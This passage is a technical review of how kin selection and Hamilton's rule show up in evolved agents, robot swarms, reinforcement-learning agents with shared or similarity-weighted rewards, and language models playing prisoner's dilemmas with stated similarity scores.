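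This comparison is somewhat biased against kin recognition. A newborn placed at random has about a 1.2% chance of landing inside its parent's 11 × 11 window, so parents could seldom recognise their young. Scattering therefore removed most of the use of recognition as well as viscosity. But removing the marker left parents with a fairly good substitute, because an infant next to an adult that has just reproduced is probably that adult's offspring.

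Scattering the newborns is nevertheless the best evidence in the paper that kinship mattered. Infants still needed food and had adults near them, but those adults were rarely their parents. If agents had fed infants for reasons unrelated to kinship, moving the newborns should have made less difference. A cleaner experiment would swap newborns between neighbouring parents, which would change whose young each adult met without changing how crowded the area was.

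Viscosity could help altruism evolve here, even though in Taylor's model competition among relatives cancels its effect. The limit of 2,500 agents applies to the whole grid, so when the population is full, an infant that survives prevents a birth that would usually have been far from its parent. At least three quarters of the tiles are free of agents at any time, so newborns have places to go. Parents also live on alongside their offspring and can give food to infants, who need it most.

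Competition for plants is more local. The grid grows at most 30 plants per step, worth 600 units, enough for only about 545 agents that act at every step. An infant that survives and stays nearby will eat plants that its relatives could have eaten. Whether this offset much of the benefit depends on how far agents moved and how close the population was to its limit, neither of which the paper reports. Gardner and Barteškaitė (2025), in *Choosy dispersal promotes the evolution of altruism*, argue that altruism does better when individuals are choosy about dispersing, and agents that can see their surroundings could evolve to be choosy.

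### Parental care or altruism?

Many biologists would not call a parent that feeds its own young an altruist. Foster (2008) classifies social acts by their effects on lifetime personal reproduction, and a parent that feeds its young may have more surviving offspring than one that does not. *Extraordinary siblings* likewise attributes parental care to ordinary selection for surviving offspring, and uses kin selection to explain traits that spread by helping relatives have more offspring.

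The objection is strong because a theory of parental care predicts the main result without reference to kin selection. In the model from *Population-Level Density Dependence Influences the Origin and Maintenance of Parental Care*, selection favours the origin of care most strongly when many eggs would die without it. The feeding experiment showed much the same pattern when infancy became harder.

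Feeding one's young can be described as a direct gain for the parent or as help given to kin, but both descriptions count the same births and deaths. Suppose an adult that never feeds its young has ten offspring, of which two reach adulthood. An adult that feeds them has only eight, but four survive. A biologist who counts surviving offspring sees a direct gain of 2. A biologist who credits survival to the infants sees a parent that gives up two births, each with a 0.2 chance of producing an adult, and eight infants whose chances of survival each rise by 0.3. With r = 1, the net effect is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. Hamilton treated parental care as one case of his rule, and *No evidence for kin recognition in a passerine bird* uses parents feeding their young to illustrate it. West, Griffin and Gardner warn in *Social semantics* that using one term for different things can lead to disputes, and much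 of the disagreement over these two descriptions seems to be of that kind.

The choice of terms affects how much the experiment shows, because it gives no evidence that agents will make sacrifices for relatives other than their offspring. In this asexual population, siblings are almost as closely related as parents and offspring, so kin selection predicts that a well-fed agent should feed a starving sibling. Selection for an agent's own surviving offspring does not predict this. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not give the agents a marker for siblings or count gifts to siblings separately. A version that did both would be a better test of altruism.

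### Selection without genes or a score

Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest their result may point to a more general account of kin selection, because their agents have no discrete genes and nothing explicitly maximises fitness. They propose that as infancy gets harder, lineages that do not feed their young become more likely to die out.

They are right that kin selection needs neither, but Price's equation already covers this case, and natural selection has no explicit fitness function either. Fitness still varies by degree under the minimal criterion, because an agent that finds more food can have more offspring. Lineages therefore differ in how fast they grow as well as in whether they survive.

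The designers still influence the outcome by setting how many units each action takes. A parent gives up 30 units to produce an offspring that starts with 65, so each birth adds 35 units to the world. If parents had to give up the full 65, another birth would take more units relative to a meal, which would probably favour feeding.

### Earlier programs that shared food

To the researchers' knowledge, the paper's result is the first demonstration of kin selection emerging under continuous neuroevolution. Almost twenty years earlier, Spector, Klein and colleagues (2005) had reported a similar experiment with evolved computer programs in *Emergence of Collective Behavior in Evolving Populations of Flying Agents*. Their simulated agents flew around a three-dimensional world looking for food. The agents' programs produced their own offspring, which appeared near their mothers. The programs could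 also transfer small amounts of energy to the nearest agent of similar or different colour if it had less energy than the giver.

The researchers compared four versions of the transfer. In "charity", the recipient gained whatever the giver lost. "Mutual" sharing worked the same way, but only if the recipient had tried to share at least once. In "waste", the giver's energy disappeared, and in "noop", the instruction did nothing. They ran 1,625 simulations at four levels of food stability and analysed the 936 in which the population sustained itself for long enough.

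With these controls, one can examine the two sides of Hamilton's rule separately. Charity and waste cost the giver the same, so if charity is more common, some of its benefit must be going to agents that share. Charity was more common than waste at three of the four levels of stability. The noop instruction costs nothing, so sharing must become more common than noop before one can conclude that rb exceeds c. Neither charity nor mutual sharing was ever significantly more common than noop, and charity was significantly less common where food was least stable.

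Spector and colleagues took the results as evidence that sharing was adaptive, since agents often shared about as much as they used the free instruction. A more cautious conclusion is that the benefits of sharing roughly offset its costs. The later experiment would have benefited from a similar control. Its agents choose actions at random, weighted by the probabilities their networks produce, so some feeding would probably persist even if it helped nobody.

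### Robots that leave food for others

In *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* (2011), Montanier and Bredeche simulated 100 robots that evolved by a method real robots can run without a central computer. Each robot continually broadcast slightly mutated copies of its genome to nearby robots. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it discarded its own genome and picked one at random from those it had received. A genome therefore spread by keeping its robot active and bringing it close to others.

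Each food item held 50 units. When a robot harvested any of it, the item disappeared and grew back after a delay proportional to the amount taken. Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism as the energy a robot could have taken and stored but left behind. They varied the longest delay between 25 and 400 steps, with 600 runs at each setting. Robots left almost nothing when the longest delay was short, began leaving some food when it reached 100 steps, and did not leave much more as it grew further.

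This measure may overstate altruism. Because the delay is proportional to the amount taken, two bites of 25 units make food unavailable for the same total time as one bite of 50. A robot helps the others only if it eats less overall, and it can take small bites without eating less.

To test the effect of kinship, Montanier and Bredeche made robots favour received genomes similar to the one they had just used. This roughly doubled the energy left behind, but fewer robots remained active. The increase is consistent with kin selection, although they did not measure relatedness relative to the population average. If the new rule made all the robots more alike, relatedness in this sense may not have risen. The rule also replaced random choice with a preference for familiar genomes, which may have slowed the spread of better foraging.

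In a later experiment, Montanier and Bredeche (*Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, 2013) forced robots to leave either 5 or 40 of the 50 units in each food item and let their movement evolve while food became scarcer. They expected the more generous robots to travel less, because staying put keeps relatives together. They cited Taylor for this, although Taylor's cancellation result does not support it. When food was scarce, the more generous robots travelled more.

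The researchers then placed the evolved networks in the same easy environment, with selection switched off. Now the robots that had evolved under the more generous rule covered less ground. This comparison was fairer because all the robots faced the same conditions, but it does not show that kinship was the cause. An item that loses only 10 units grows back in a fifth of the maximum time, so a robot would benefit from circling the same patch even among unrelated robots.

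When the amount left behind could also evolve, robots left nothing while food was plentiful and about 5 units once it became scarce. Yet more populations survived a long period of severe scarcity if the experimenters had forced them to leave 40 units. In the 2011 experiment, robots instead left more food than was best for the population's survival. After food began growing back faster, they briefly left less and more of them stayed active, but both measures then returned to their usual levels for that environment. Hamilton's rule does not predict that altruism will evolve to the level that is best for the group.

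### Restraint that pays and rules written in advance

Selfish behaviour can also decline without any altruism. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) began with 16,384 random programs, each 32 bytes long. The programs ran in pairs in a shared memory and reproduced by overwriting their partners. One instruction let a program steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Stealing became rare even when partners met at random and could not remember one another.

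Jha and colleagues explain that theft drains the energy both programs need to run, so a thief may fail to finish copying itself. If so, a program that refrains from stealing benefits itself, and its restraint is not altruism. Relatedness may also matter, because a program that overwrites its partner turns it into a copy of itself, which can then run on the energy left with the partner. When the researchers distributed energy unevenly, populations whose programs were paired at random collapsed into simpler programs with less energy, while populations whose programs interacted only with neighbours kept their energy and complexity.

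Other recent systems have kin effects or Hamilton's rule built in. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a cell gains 0.5 units of energy when all eight of its neighbours are chemically similar to it, so the software rewards clustering with kin whether or not any cell has evolved to help. In *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (Butler and Egerstedt, 2025), robots weigh costs and benefits to decide when to help, with productivity in place of offspring and the relation between their goals in place of kinship. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) applies a similar condition to robots' choice of routes, and *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) applies a similar condition to transfers of robots between teams. These three papers use the rule as a design principle,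 so their success would not show that altruism evolves when rb exceeds c.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation with language model agents in which a dying parent passes its remaining health points to its descendants, and calls this a computational version of Hamilton's rule. The designers wrote the inheritance rule themselves. A dying parent has no further use for the points, so the cost of giving them away is zero and any benefit to a relative satisfies Hamilton's rule.

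## Reinforcement learning agents that share rewards or meet their like

Agents that only learn have no relatives, unlike agents that copy themselves, so a researcher who wants them to behave like kin has to provide a substitute for kinship. One way is to add part of another agent's payoff to the training reward, and another is to control which agents play together. Rosseau and colleagues tried both, using artificial genotypes.

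### Genotypes that change only the reward

Each agent carried a genotype, a short list of genes that affected its behaviour only through its reward. The similarity h of two agents was the fraction of positions at which their genes matched. After every game, an agent's training reward was its own payoff plus h times its opponent's. For example, agents with the genotypes 1111 and 1110 matched at three of four positions, so each added three quarters of the other's payoff to its own.

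The first experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible genotype with six genes and two variants per gene. Each agent played the donation game against all the agents, including itself, with c fixed at 1 and b varied. The agents were value-based learners that used only the immediate reward. Each agent's input identified its opponent but did not include the opponent's genotype or past moves, and the agent kept a separate pair of estimates for each opponent. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the others, whether they started as cooperators, defectors or a mixture. Without the similarity term, they all defected.

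The match with Hamilton's rule that Rosseau and colleagues report follows from the reward formula, because giving changes an agent's reward by hb − c, and the same would hold for any reward weight. The agent keeps separate estimates for each opponent, so it faces 64 independent choices between two actions. The experiment does show that the agents could learn from experience which opponents were worth helping, without seeing any genotypes. This learned kin recognition works only because the program calculates every similarity and adds the result to the reward.

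### Similarity overstates relatedness

The similarity h is not the r in Hamilton's rule. With two equally common variants per gene, two random genotypes match at half of their positions, so strangers have a similarity of 1/2. Using h as relatedness repeats Washburn's fallacy. Measured relative to the average, relatedness is

r = (h − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 2h − 1

The difference is large. The table shows the 64 opponents of any one agent, with b = 4 and c = 1.

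| Matching genes | Opponents | h | hb − c | r | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −3.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −2.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.67 | +1.67 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.83 | +2.33 | 0.67 | +1.67 |
| 6 (itself) | 1 | 1 | +3 | 1 | +3 |

An agent cooperates with 57 of the 64 agents under the reward formula, but would cooperate with 22 under Hamilton's rule. Fifteen of the agents it helps are less similar to it than a random member of the population. If payoffs were offspring, helping those fifteen would make the helper's genes rarer even if it didn't reduce the helper's own payoff.

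A designer may choose any reward weight, and h is an acceptable one for getting agents to cooperate. It is a problem only if someone treats the resulting threshold as evidence about kin selection. More variants per gene would reduce this problem. With v equally common variants, strangers match at 1/v of their positions and r = (vh − 1)/(v − 1), so h and r are almost the same with a hundred variants.

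### Communities with the same genotype

In the second experiment, the agents could not tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. There were eight genotypes, each carried by a community of eight agents. Every agent had nine neighbours on average, and links within a community were more likely than links between communities. Rosseau and colleagues varied the ratio of the two probabilities, η, which represents how far animals move from their birthplace. As they had predicted, agents cooperated more when η was low and when b was large compared with c.

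Here too the threshold follows from the formula. Agents from different communities have an average similarity of 3/7, so an agent's average similarity to its neighbours is

H = (7 + 24η) / (7 + 56η)

With η = 0.1, H is about 0.75, and giving is favoured once b exceeds 1.34c. When links between communities are as likely as links within them, η is 1, H is 0.49, and b must exceed 2.03c. Agents differ in how many of their neighbours come from their own community, so they should not all start giving at the same ratio of b to c.

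Converting these values to relatedness changes the conclusion. For η = 0.1, r is about 0.49 and the threshold rises to 2.03c. For η = 1, r is −1/63, the usual value for random members of a population of 64, so no benefit would be large enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule. The agents also never moved, bred or competed for places, so the network reproduces one effect of limited dispersal, meeting relatives, but omits the competition among relatives that cancels this effect in Taylor's model.

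Some agents on these networks cooperated even when the reward had no similarity term, though none had done so in the first experiment. The payoffs do not explain this, because without that term giving lowers an agent's reward by c whoever its neighbours are. One possible cause is that the agents explored less as training went on. An agent that tries giving while its neighbours happen to be giving too may overestimate how much giving adds to its reward, and stop exploring before it can correct the estimate.

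### How much reward selfish agents must share

The threshold is known before training in the donation game, but usually not in longer games. An agent that leaves an apple on a tree gives up one unit of reward, but the gain to others depends on how quickly apples grow back and who is there to pick them. Willis and colleagues measured the threshold in such games by increasing how much reward agents shared until selfish agents became cooperative.

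They used the sharing scheme described earlier, in which each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. Dividing an agent's reward by s does not change which actions it prefers, so in a group of n agents, sharing is equivalent to counting every other agent's payoff with a weight of

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s)

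Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) had already calculated the self-interest level for small games that can be used to check this conversion. The earlier value of 3/4 for two players with b = 3 and c = 1 gives w = 1/3, which equals c/b. In a three-player version where the other two players split each gift of 3, the level is 3/5, and w is again 1/3. In another version, the players sit in a circle and each can give only to the next. They can keep 3/5 of their rewards if they must share equally with everyone, or 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose gifts it receives. In both cases, the weight on the player who benefits from each gift is 1/3.

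The weight w is therefore easier to compare between games than s, which falls as groups get larger even if w stays the same. With w = 0.4, an agent keeps 71% of its reward in a pair, 29% in a group of seven and 2.5% in a group of a hundred.

#### Apples that grow back

The three games came from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a patch that loses its last apple stays empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a river is clean enough, and agents get no reward for cleaning it.

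Every agent had its own network and learned by proximal policy optimisation. Willis and colleagues first trained the agents without sharing, starting with one agent and adding others one by one. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apple patches, but groups of five or more stripped them because each agent bore too small a share of the future loss. The researchers then introduced sharing and increased it in stages, with 18 million steps of training per stage and five repetitions. The table gives the average number of apples a whole group collected per episode for the weights closest to the threshold.

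| Reward weight w | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the change came between w = 1/3 and w = 0.4. The published self-interest level of 0.29 converts to w = 0.41 because it is rounded. The researchers set the ratio of the weight on an agent's own reward to the weight on each other agent's at exactly 5 to 2, which gives w = 0.4. From this range of w, the estimated gain to the others together is between 2.5 and 3 apples for each apple that a restrained agent gives up. If apples were offspring, and the young competed only with the wider population, groups of full siblings would hold back but groups of half-siblings would not.

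The threshold in Clean Up was somewhat higher, between 0.4 and 0.5, but the evidence is weaker. The number of apples rose more gradually, and the estimate depends on a statistical cut-off. Willis and colleagues counted a weight as worse than the best one if p was below 0.1, and p was 0.06 at w = 0.4. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the threshold would have fallen in the same range as in Commons Harvest.

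In recordings of Clean Up from before rewards were shared, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. It gave up apples but did not give up training reward, because it received a share of every apple the others ate.

#### A game that turned out not to be a dilemma

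Sharing rewards slightly reduced the group's total in Externality Mushrooms, even though this game seemed to offer the clearest case of altruism. Besides the selfish red mushrooms and altruistic blue ones described earlier, it has green mushrooms, which yield a reward of 2 split among all five agents.

Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms was in each agent's own interest. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when others eat the new ones. Agents trained from the start in a group of five did not learn this, because the benefit came long after the eating, and they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Agents trained in groups that grew gradually did learn it. A lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom, so it has an obvious reason to start eating them.

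Agents can therefore look selfish when they are just bad at pursuing their own interests. In such a game, a higher reward weight targets selfishness rather than this lack of skill.

#### What the threshold measures

In the genotype experiments, the researchers chose b, c and the weight, so they knew in advance where cooperation would begin. Willis and colleagues chose only the weight. The costs and benefits depended on how the apples grew, the layout of the map and the behaviour of seven learning agents. Nobody had set the ratio of costs to benefits, so the researchers had to find the threshold by experiment.

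The existence of a threshold is less of a finding, because a weight of 1 amounts to a team reward, which makes cooperation worthwhile in any game where it raises the group's total. The experiment's estimate of c/b rests on the assumption that agents cooperate when wb exceeds c, which the experiment does not test.

The threshold also depends on where training begins. Willis and colleagues trained further agents that had first learned each game alone. With a weight slightly below the measured threshold, these agents also came to cooperate, though more slowly. Breaking a habit of overharvesting evidently takes a higher weight than preventing it. This is to be expected from the earlier game with a synergy bonus, where the spread of cooperation depended on the share of cooperators.

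The staged training may also have affected the estimate. Agents at w = 0.4 had already trained through all the stages with lower weights, so part of their improvement could come from longer training. Keeping some groups at w = 1/3 for the same total time would show whether it does.

Existing data could allow a proper test of the inequality. Willis and colleagues mixed trained cooperators and defectors in every proportion and recorded what each type earned, but they used these figures only to check whether each game was a social dilemma. One could also use them to calculate how much an agent loses by cooperating and how much the others gain, predict the weight at which selfish agents should switch to cooperating, and compare it with the weight at which they did.

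### Matching cooperators with each other

Another way to replace kinship is to change which agents play together without changing their payoffs. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Jane Wang, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind compared this approach with evolved rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, two games much like those above. Each game had five players drawn from a population of 50.

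Each agent learned its behaviour by a policy-gradient method. In most versions it also had a reward network, a very small neural network that used the recent rewards of all five players to compute a bonus added to the agent's own reward. The reward network stayed fixed while the agent learned, but evolved through population-based training, the hybrid method mentioned earlier.

In some versions, the program chose the players in each game at random. In others, it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup, it measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it treated agents as cooperative if they had earned less than the average player. The Harvest measure is rather crude, because it also classes incompetent agents as cooperative.

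| Players in a game | Reward network | Group's return |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 0 in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Matched by cooperativeness | None | Same as random players without one |
| Matched by cooperativeness | One per agent | Very high |
| Random | One shared by the group | Very high |

Hamilton's rule predicts the failure in the second row. When a program draws players at random from a population of 50, their relatedness is −1/49, practically zero. An agent whose reward network makes it clean the river helps other agents regardless of which reward networks they have, and it earns less than those with other networks, so selection removes networks like its own.

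Matching changes this by creating a greenbeard effect. If agents clean because of their reward networks, grouping them by how much they clean also groups similar reward networks, so the benefits of cleaning go to others with the same tendency. The program measured behaviour directly, so an agent could not pass for a cleaner without cleaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that games of this kind do not normally provide such honest signals. Clune's digital organisms had a similar guarantee against faking.

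Matching did nothing without a reward network, probably because learning destroyed any tendency to clean. The program still copied the weights of successful agents, so in principle such a tendency could have spread through the weights. But an agent that cleans more gets better partners in the next game, while its learning algorithm credits actions only with rewards from the same game. Every agent was therefore learning to clean less between rounds of copying. Learning cannot change a reward network, so selection has something stable to act on, and the network then shapes what each agent learns. If this explanation is right, hybrid training needs assortment in a trait that learning does not change.

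The matched agents are evidence that altruism increases with relatedness, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but not that it becomes favored once relatedness exceeds c/b. The researchers did not measure how similar the matched reward networks were, and they compared only two ways of grouping agents. They could have produced a range of relatedness to compare with c/b by grouping a varying share of the players by rank and the rest at random.

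### One reward network for the whole group

In the last row of the table, the five players were chosen at random but shared one reward network, which the program evolved in a separate population. This worked as well as matching, and as well as a reward that researchers had earlier designed by hand to make agents averse to unequal outcomes. The program ranked the shared networks by the group's total, so selection between groups might seem to explain the result.

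Sharing alone would probably have been enough. When all five players use the same reward network, their average return is one fifth of the total, so scoring each network by the average return of the individuals that used it would have ranked the networks in the same order as the total does. Sharing matters because it means a network can never do well at the expense of another network in the same game.

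The reward that leads to the highest total payoff after learning can differ from the total itself. The evolved rewards included a bonus from two internal units and were not a simple sum of everyone's payoffs. In Cleanup, one unit evolved to have almost no effect, and agents received a bonus when others did well. In Harvest, both units had strong effects in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there needed a more complex reward to keep others from taking too many apples. Willis and colleagues similarly found that their agents did best with a weight near the threshold, not with a full team reward. They suggest that agents have trouble learning from a team reward because it carries little information about their own actions.

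Players could also tag one another. The tagger lost 1 point and the tagged player lost 50. By the earlier condition for spite, harming a random member of a population of 50 is favored if the harm exceeds 49 times the actor's own loss, so this penalty was large enough. Tagging in Harvest was more common when each agent had its own reward network than when the group shared one of the same type. This is consistent with spite, but the margin is tiny, and tagging can also protect apples or punish greedy players.

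All these methods require information about other agents' rewards. Wang and colleagues gave their reward networks the true rewards, and note that this is seldom possible in real systems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies agents that see what happens to others but not the rewards others receive, which they estimate from their own rewards in similar situations. These estimates provide the benefits of the true rewards in some settings but not in others. They are likely to be wrong when agents value the same outcome differently, as two relatives might value food differently if only one of them is hungry.

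### Rewards for living relatives

The genotype experiments used fixed payoffs. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) had earlier built a world in which agents reproduced and died, and rewarded them for the survival of their genes. At every step, an agent's reward was the sum of its similarity to each living agent, including itself. When it died, it received a final reward for the relatives that would be alive afterwards, with later steps counting for less.

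In the simpler of two worlds, five founders started on a 50 × 50 grid, each with a different gene. Offspring were exact copies, so two agents had a similarity of 1 or 0. Agents ate one unit of food per step, could have offspring between the ages of 5 and 40, and died after 50. They could attack a neighbour, and an agent that killed another received half of its food. Each agent could see how similar nearby agents were to itself. A separate network controlled each family and changed through learning, so here too the genes did not contain any behaviour.

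The agents' behaviour went through four stages. At first they learned to survive and to attack everyone they met, which did little damage to their families because they rarely met relatives. Then they began to reproduce, met more relatives and killed many of them. In the third stage, they learned to spare kin and attack others, and their average lifespan reached its peak. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill and eat them, and the population grew further.

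To test how much this cannibalism mattered, Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family, and the family became smaller. Doing the same with agents from before the fourth stage made the family larger, so killing relatives helped a family only once its members had learned which relatives to kill. The researchers also hid kinship information from the agents. Genetic diversity then declined more slowly once the world was full, which suggests that agents had been using the information to help large families displace small ones.

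These are good demonstrations that agents used kinship, but the reward already made relatives valuable. The agents themselves learned only how to help them. Being eaten is also not much of a sacrifice. An agent past 40 will have no more offspring and has at most ten steps left to live. Apart from giving birth, being eaten is the only way for it to pass on food. If it has 20 units, the relative that eats it gets 10. A parent gives a newborn the same amount, and a newborn may live for 50 steps. Being eaten doesn't reduce the number of offspring the old agent has, and it increases the agent's training reward overall.

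#### How scarcity corrects the reward

Abrantes and colleagues also used raw similarity as the reward weight, but in a crowded world this does less harm than it does in the donation game. Suppose the world can feed only a fixed number of agents. An act that costs the actor c expected survivors and gives a recipient b adds b − c agents, and these displace the same number of others. If the displaced agents are a random sample with an average similarity of h̄ to the actor, the actor's reward changes by

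hb − c − h̄(b − c) = (1 − h̄)(rb − c), with r = (h − h̄) / (1 − h̄)

This is positive exactly when rb > c, with relatedness measured relative to the average, as Hamilton's rule requires. The reward formula doesn't include this average, but competition for food introduces it. With five families of equal size, h̄ is 1/5 and a stranger's relatedness is −1/4, so agents gain from a stranger's death even though the reward contains no penalty for strangers. They also gain the stranger's food, which alone would have been enough reason to attack.

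Rosseau and colleagues expect much the same when they move their genotypes to a larger game world, as they plan to do. They predict that agents will help anyone who shares a gene while food is plentiful, and favour close relatives when it runs short. In one of their examples, type A shares 60% of its genes with each of B and C, which share only 20% with each other. B and C might then become enemies while A stays on good terms with both, which is impossible between fixed teams.

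Abrantes and colleagues' second world could have shown such effects. Agents had 32 genes and two parents, so similarity could take 33 values. A single network controlled all the agents. The founders' genes survived better as training went on, and agents seemed to gather in one area to find mates. But the researchers did not report whether agents attacked distant relatives more often than close ones, or at what similarity they stopped helping. Rosseau and colleagues, who propose the same reward for one of their own experiments, say the results do not yet clearly prove that anything other than team behaviour emerged.

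Abrantes and colleagues also used the simpler world to compare learning with evolution. They trained a second set of networks with an evolutionary algorithm that scored them on family size. These families moved across the map in a diagonal line and collected food efficiently when nobody disturbed them. When the researchers put the two best families from each method in the same world, the families trained on the kinship reward consistently drove the evolved families to extinction. The comparison is not entirely fair to evolution, because the algorithm was designed for problems in which the opponents do not keep changing. Still, the result shows that gradient training can produce strongly kin-directed behaviour when the reward includes the interests of kin.

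### Controllers that apply the rule

In their controller for robots, Butler and Egerstedt, of the University of California, Irvine, replace relatedness with the ratio of the importance of two robots' tasks. If robot i's task has importance mᵢ and robot j's has mⱼ, then r = mⱼ/mᵢ, and the condition rB > C is the same as

mⱼB > mᵢC

Help is therefore allowed when it raises the robots' total progress, weighted by importance. Unlike genetic relatedness, this ratio can be greater than 1, and if it is 4 in one direction, it is 1/4 in the other. In a simulation with eight robots, Butler and Egerstedt gave one robot's task an importance of a million and most of the others an importance of 1. The other robots moved out of its way, and some temporarily moved away from their own goals.

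*Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to decide when one team should hand a robot to another. Its simulation had four teams, 16 robots in total, and missions of importance 1, 2, 6 and 20. Teams with more important missions ended up with more robots, and transfers stopped when no further set of transfers would raise the weighted total. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the condition to safety, so that robots accept extra risk to protect neighbours with more critical tasks.

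None of these designs tests the rule or involves kinship. When all tasks are equally important, r is 1 for every pair, and each robot treats every other robot as if it were a clone.

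## Language model agents told how similar they are

Butler and Egerstedt's robots help because their controller applies Hamilton's inequality. An experimenter can test a language model without programming in this rule, by describing its partner in a sentence and checking whether the model gives more when the partner is similar to it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* using similarity scores, which are percentages stating how alike the two players' decisions are. The models did not learn or reproduce during the experiment, so any effect of the score must have come from how they responded to the text.

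### Nine models and eleven scores

The prompt gave each model the rules of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an instruction to maximise its own points, and the similarity score, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. It also said that the other agent was maximising its own points and saw the same information. The model answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers at every score.

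Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. A lone cooperator got 0 and its partner got 3. This is a donation game in which each player starts with 1 point, a cooperator loses c = 1 and its partner gains b = 2, so the cooperation threshold c/b is one half.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, defected almost every time. The scores had very different effects on different models:

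| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From none to full, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From none to full, over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From none to full |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Close to random throughout, rising slowly |

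The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. With only ten answers per score, a cooperation rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Claude's peak could easily lie at a neighbouring score, but its fall to zero is too large to be chance.

### The threshold moves with the payoffs

Kundu and colleagues explain the switch with a simple model of the reasoning. Suppose both players would otherwise defect, and one considers cooperating. If the other makes the same change with probability s, the expected gain from cooperating is sb − c, so cooperating is better than defecting when s exceeds c/b. The threshold is the same when the players start from mutual cooperation, because defecting then avoids c but loses an expected sb.

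This is Hamilton's rule with the similarity score in place of relatedness, and it predicts that models start cooperating at 50% similarity. The original game is only weak evidence for the rule, because a model could also pass by cooperating with any partner described as more than half similar. Changing the payoffs is a better test. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves c/b at one half, and it had no noticeable effect on the models' choices. Raising b to 5 lowers the threshold to 20%.

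The paper describes a second, larger increase inconsistently. According to a caption, each player receives 7 extra points when the other cooperates, which makes b = 9 and the threshold 11%. The text and appendix imply b = 10 and a threshold of 10%. The discrepancy matters only at a score of 10%, where a player should be indifferent if b is 10 and should defect if b is 9. With the two increases, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated. Claude cooperated more than before at low scores, but its cooperation still dropped at very high ones.

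More reasoning also brought behaviour closer to the prediction. When the researchers set Gemini to reason at length, it defected at similarity scores below 50% and cooperated above 50%, with almost no transition. At exactly 50%, the two actions have equal expected value. Kimi chose cooperation in one answer at that score and defection, as the safer option, in another, much as sharing drifted among the evolved robots when r equalled c/b.

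Some of the variation comes from an ambiguity in the score. A score of 80% could mean that the partner copies the player's choice 80% of the time and otherwise defects, or that it makes the same choice 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Under the second reading, cooperating raises the chance that the partner cooperates by only 2s − 1, where s is the score. This is the same conversion that turned matching genes into relatedness, and it would make the threshold in the original game 75%. One of Claude's answers used this reading at a score of 80%, and calculated 1.6 points for cooperating against 1.4 for defecting. Most answers used the first reading. The lower switching points after b increased also support the first reading, because the threshold can never fall below 50% under the second.

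All of these prisoner's dilemmas were additive. With a synergy bonus, as in the earlier game with b = 3, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. Players that would otherwise defect should start cooperating if s exceeds c/(b + d), or 29%. Players that would otherwise cooperate should continue if s exceeds (c − d)/b, or 17%. Van Veelen's rule gives the same two thresholds for r. Helping spreads when rare if r exceeds the first, and persists when common if r exceeds the second. An experiment with such a game would show whether the models' choices depend on what they expect other players to do by default.

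Results from a three-player game fit the rule less well. Each player could contribute one unit to a pool, which grew by half and was split equally among all three. A contribution therefore cost its giver half a unit and gave the other two half a unit each, so c/b was again one half. Gemini cooperated at high rates from a similarity score of 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each partner follows with probability 50%, both follow only 25% of the time. But the payoffs are additive, so the expected gain depends only on the average number of partners that follow. Most of these models therefore contributed less than they would have under the reasoning attributed to them.

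### Evidence about a partner and influence over it

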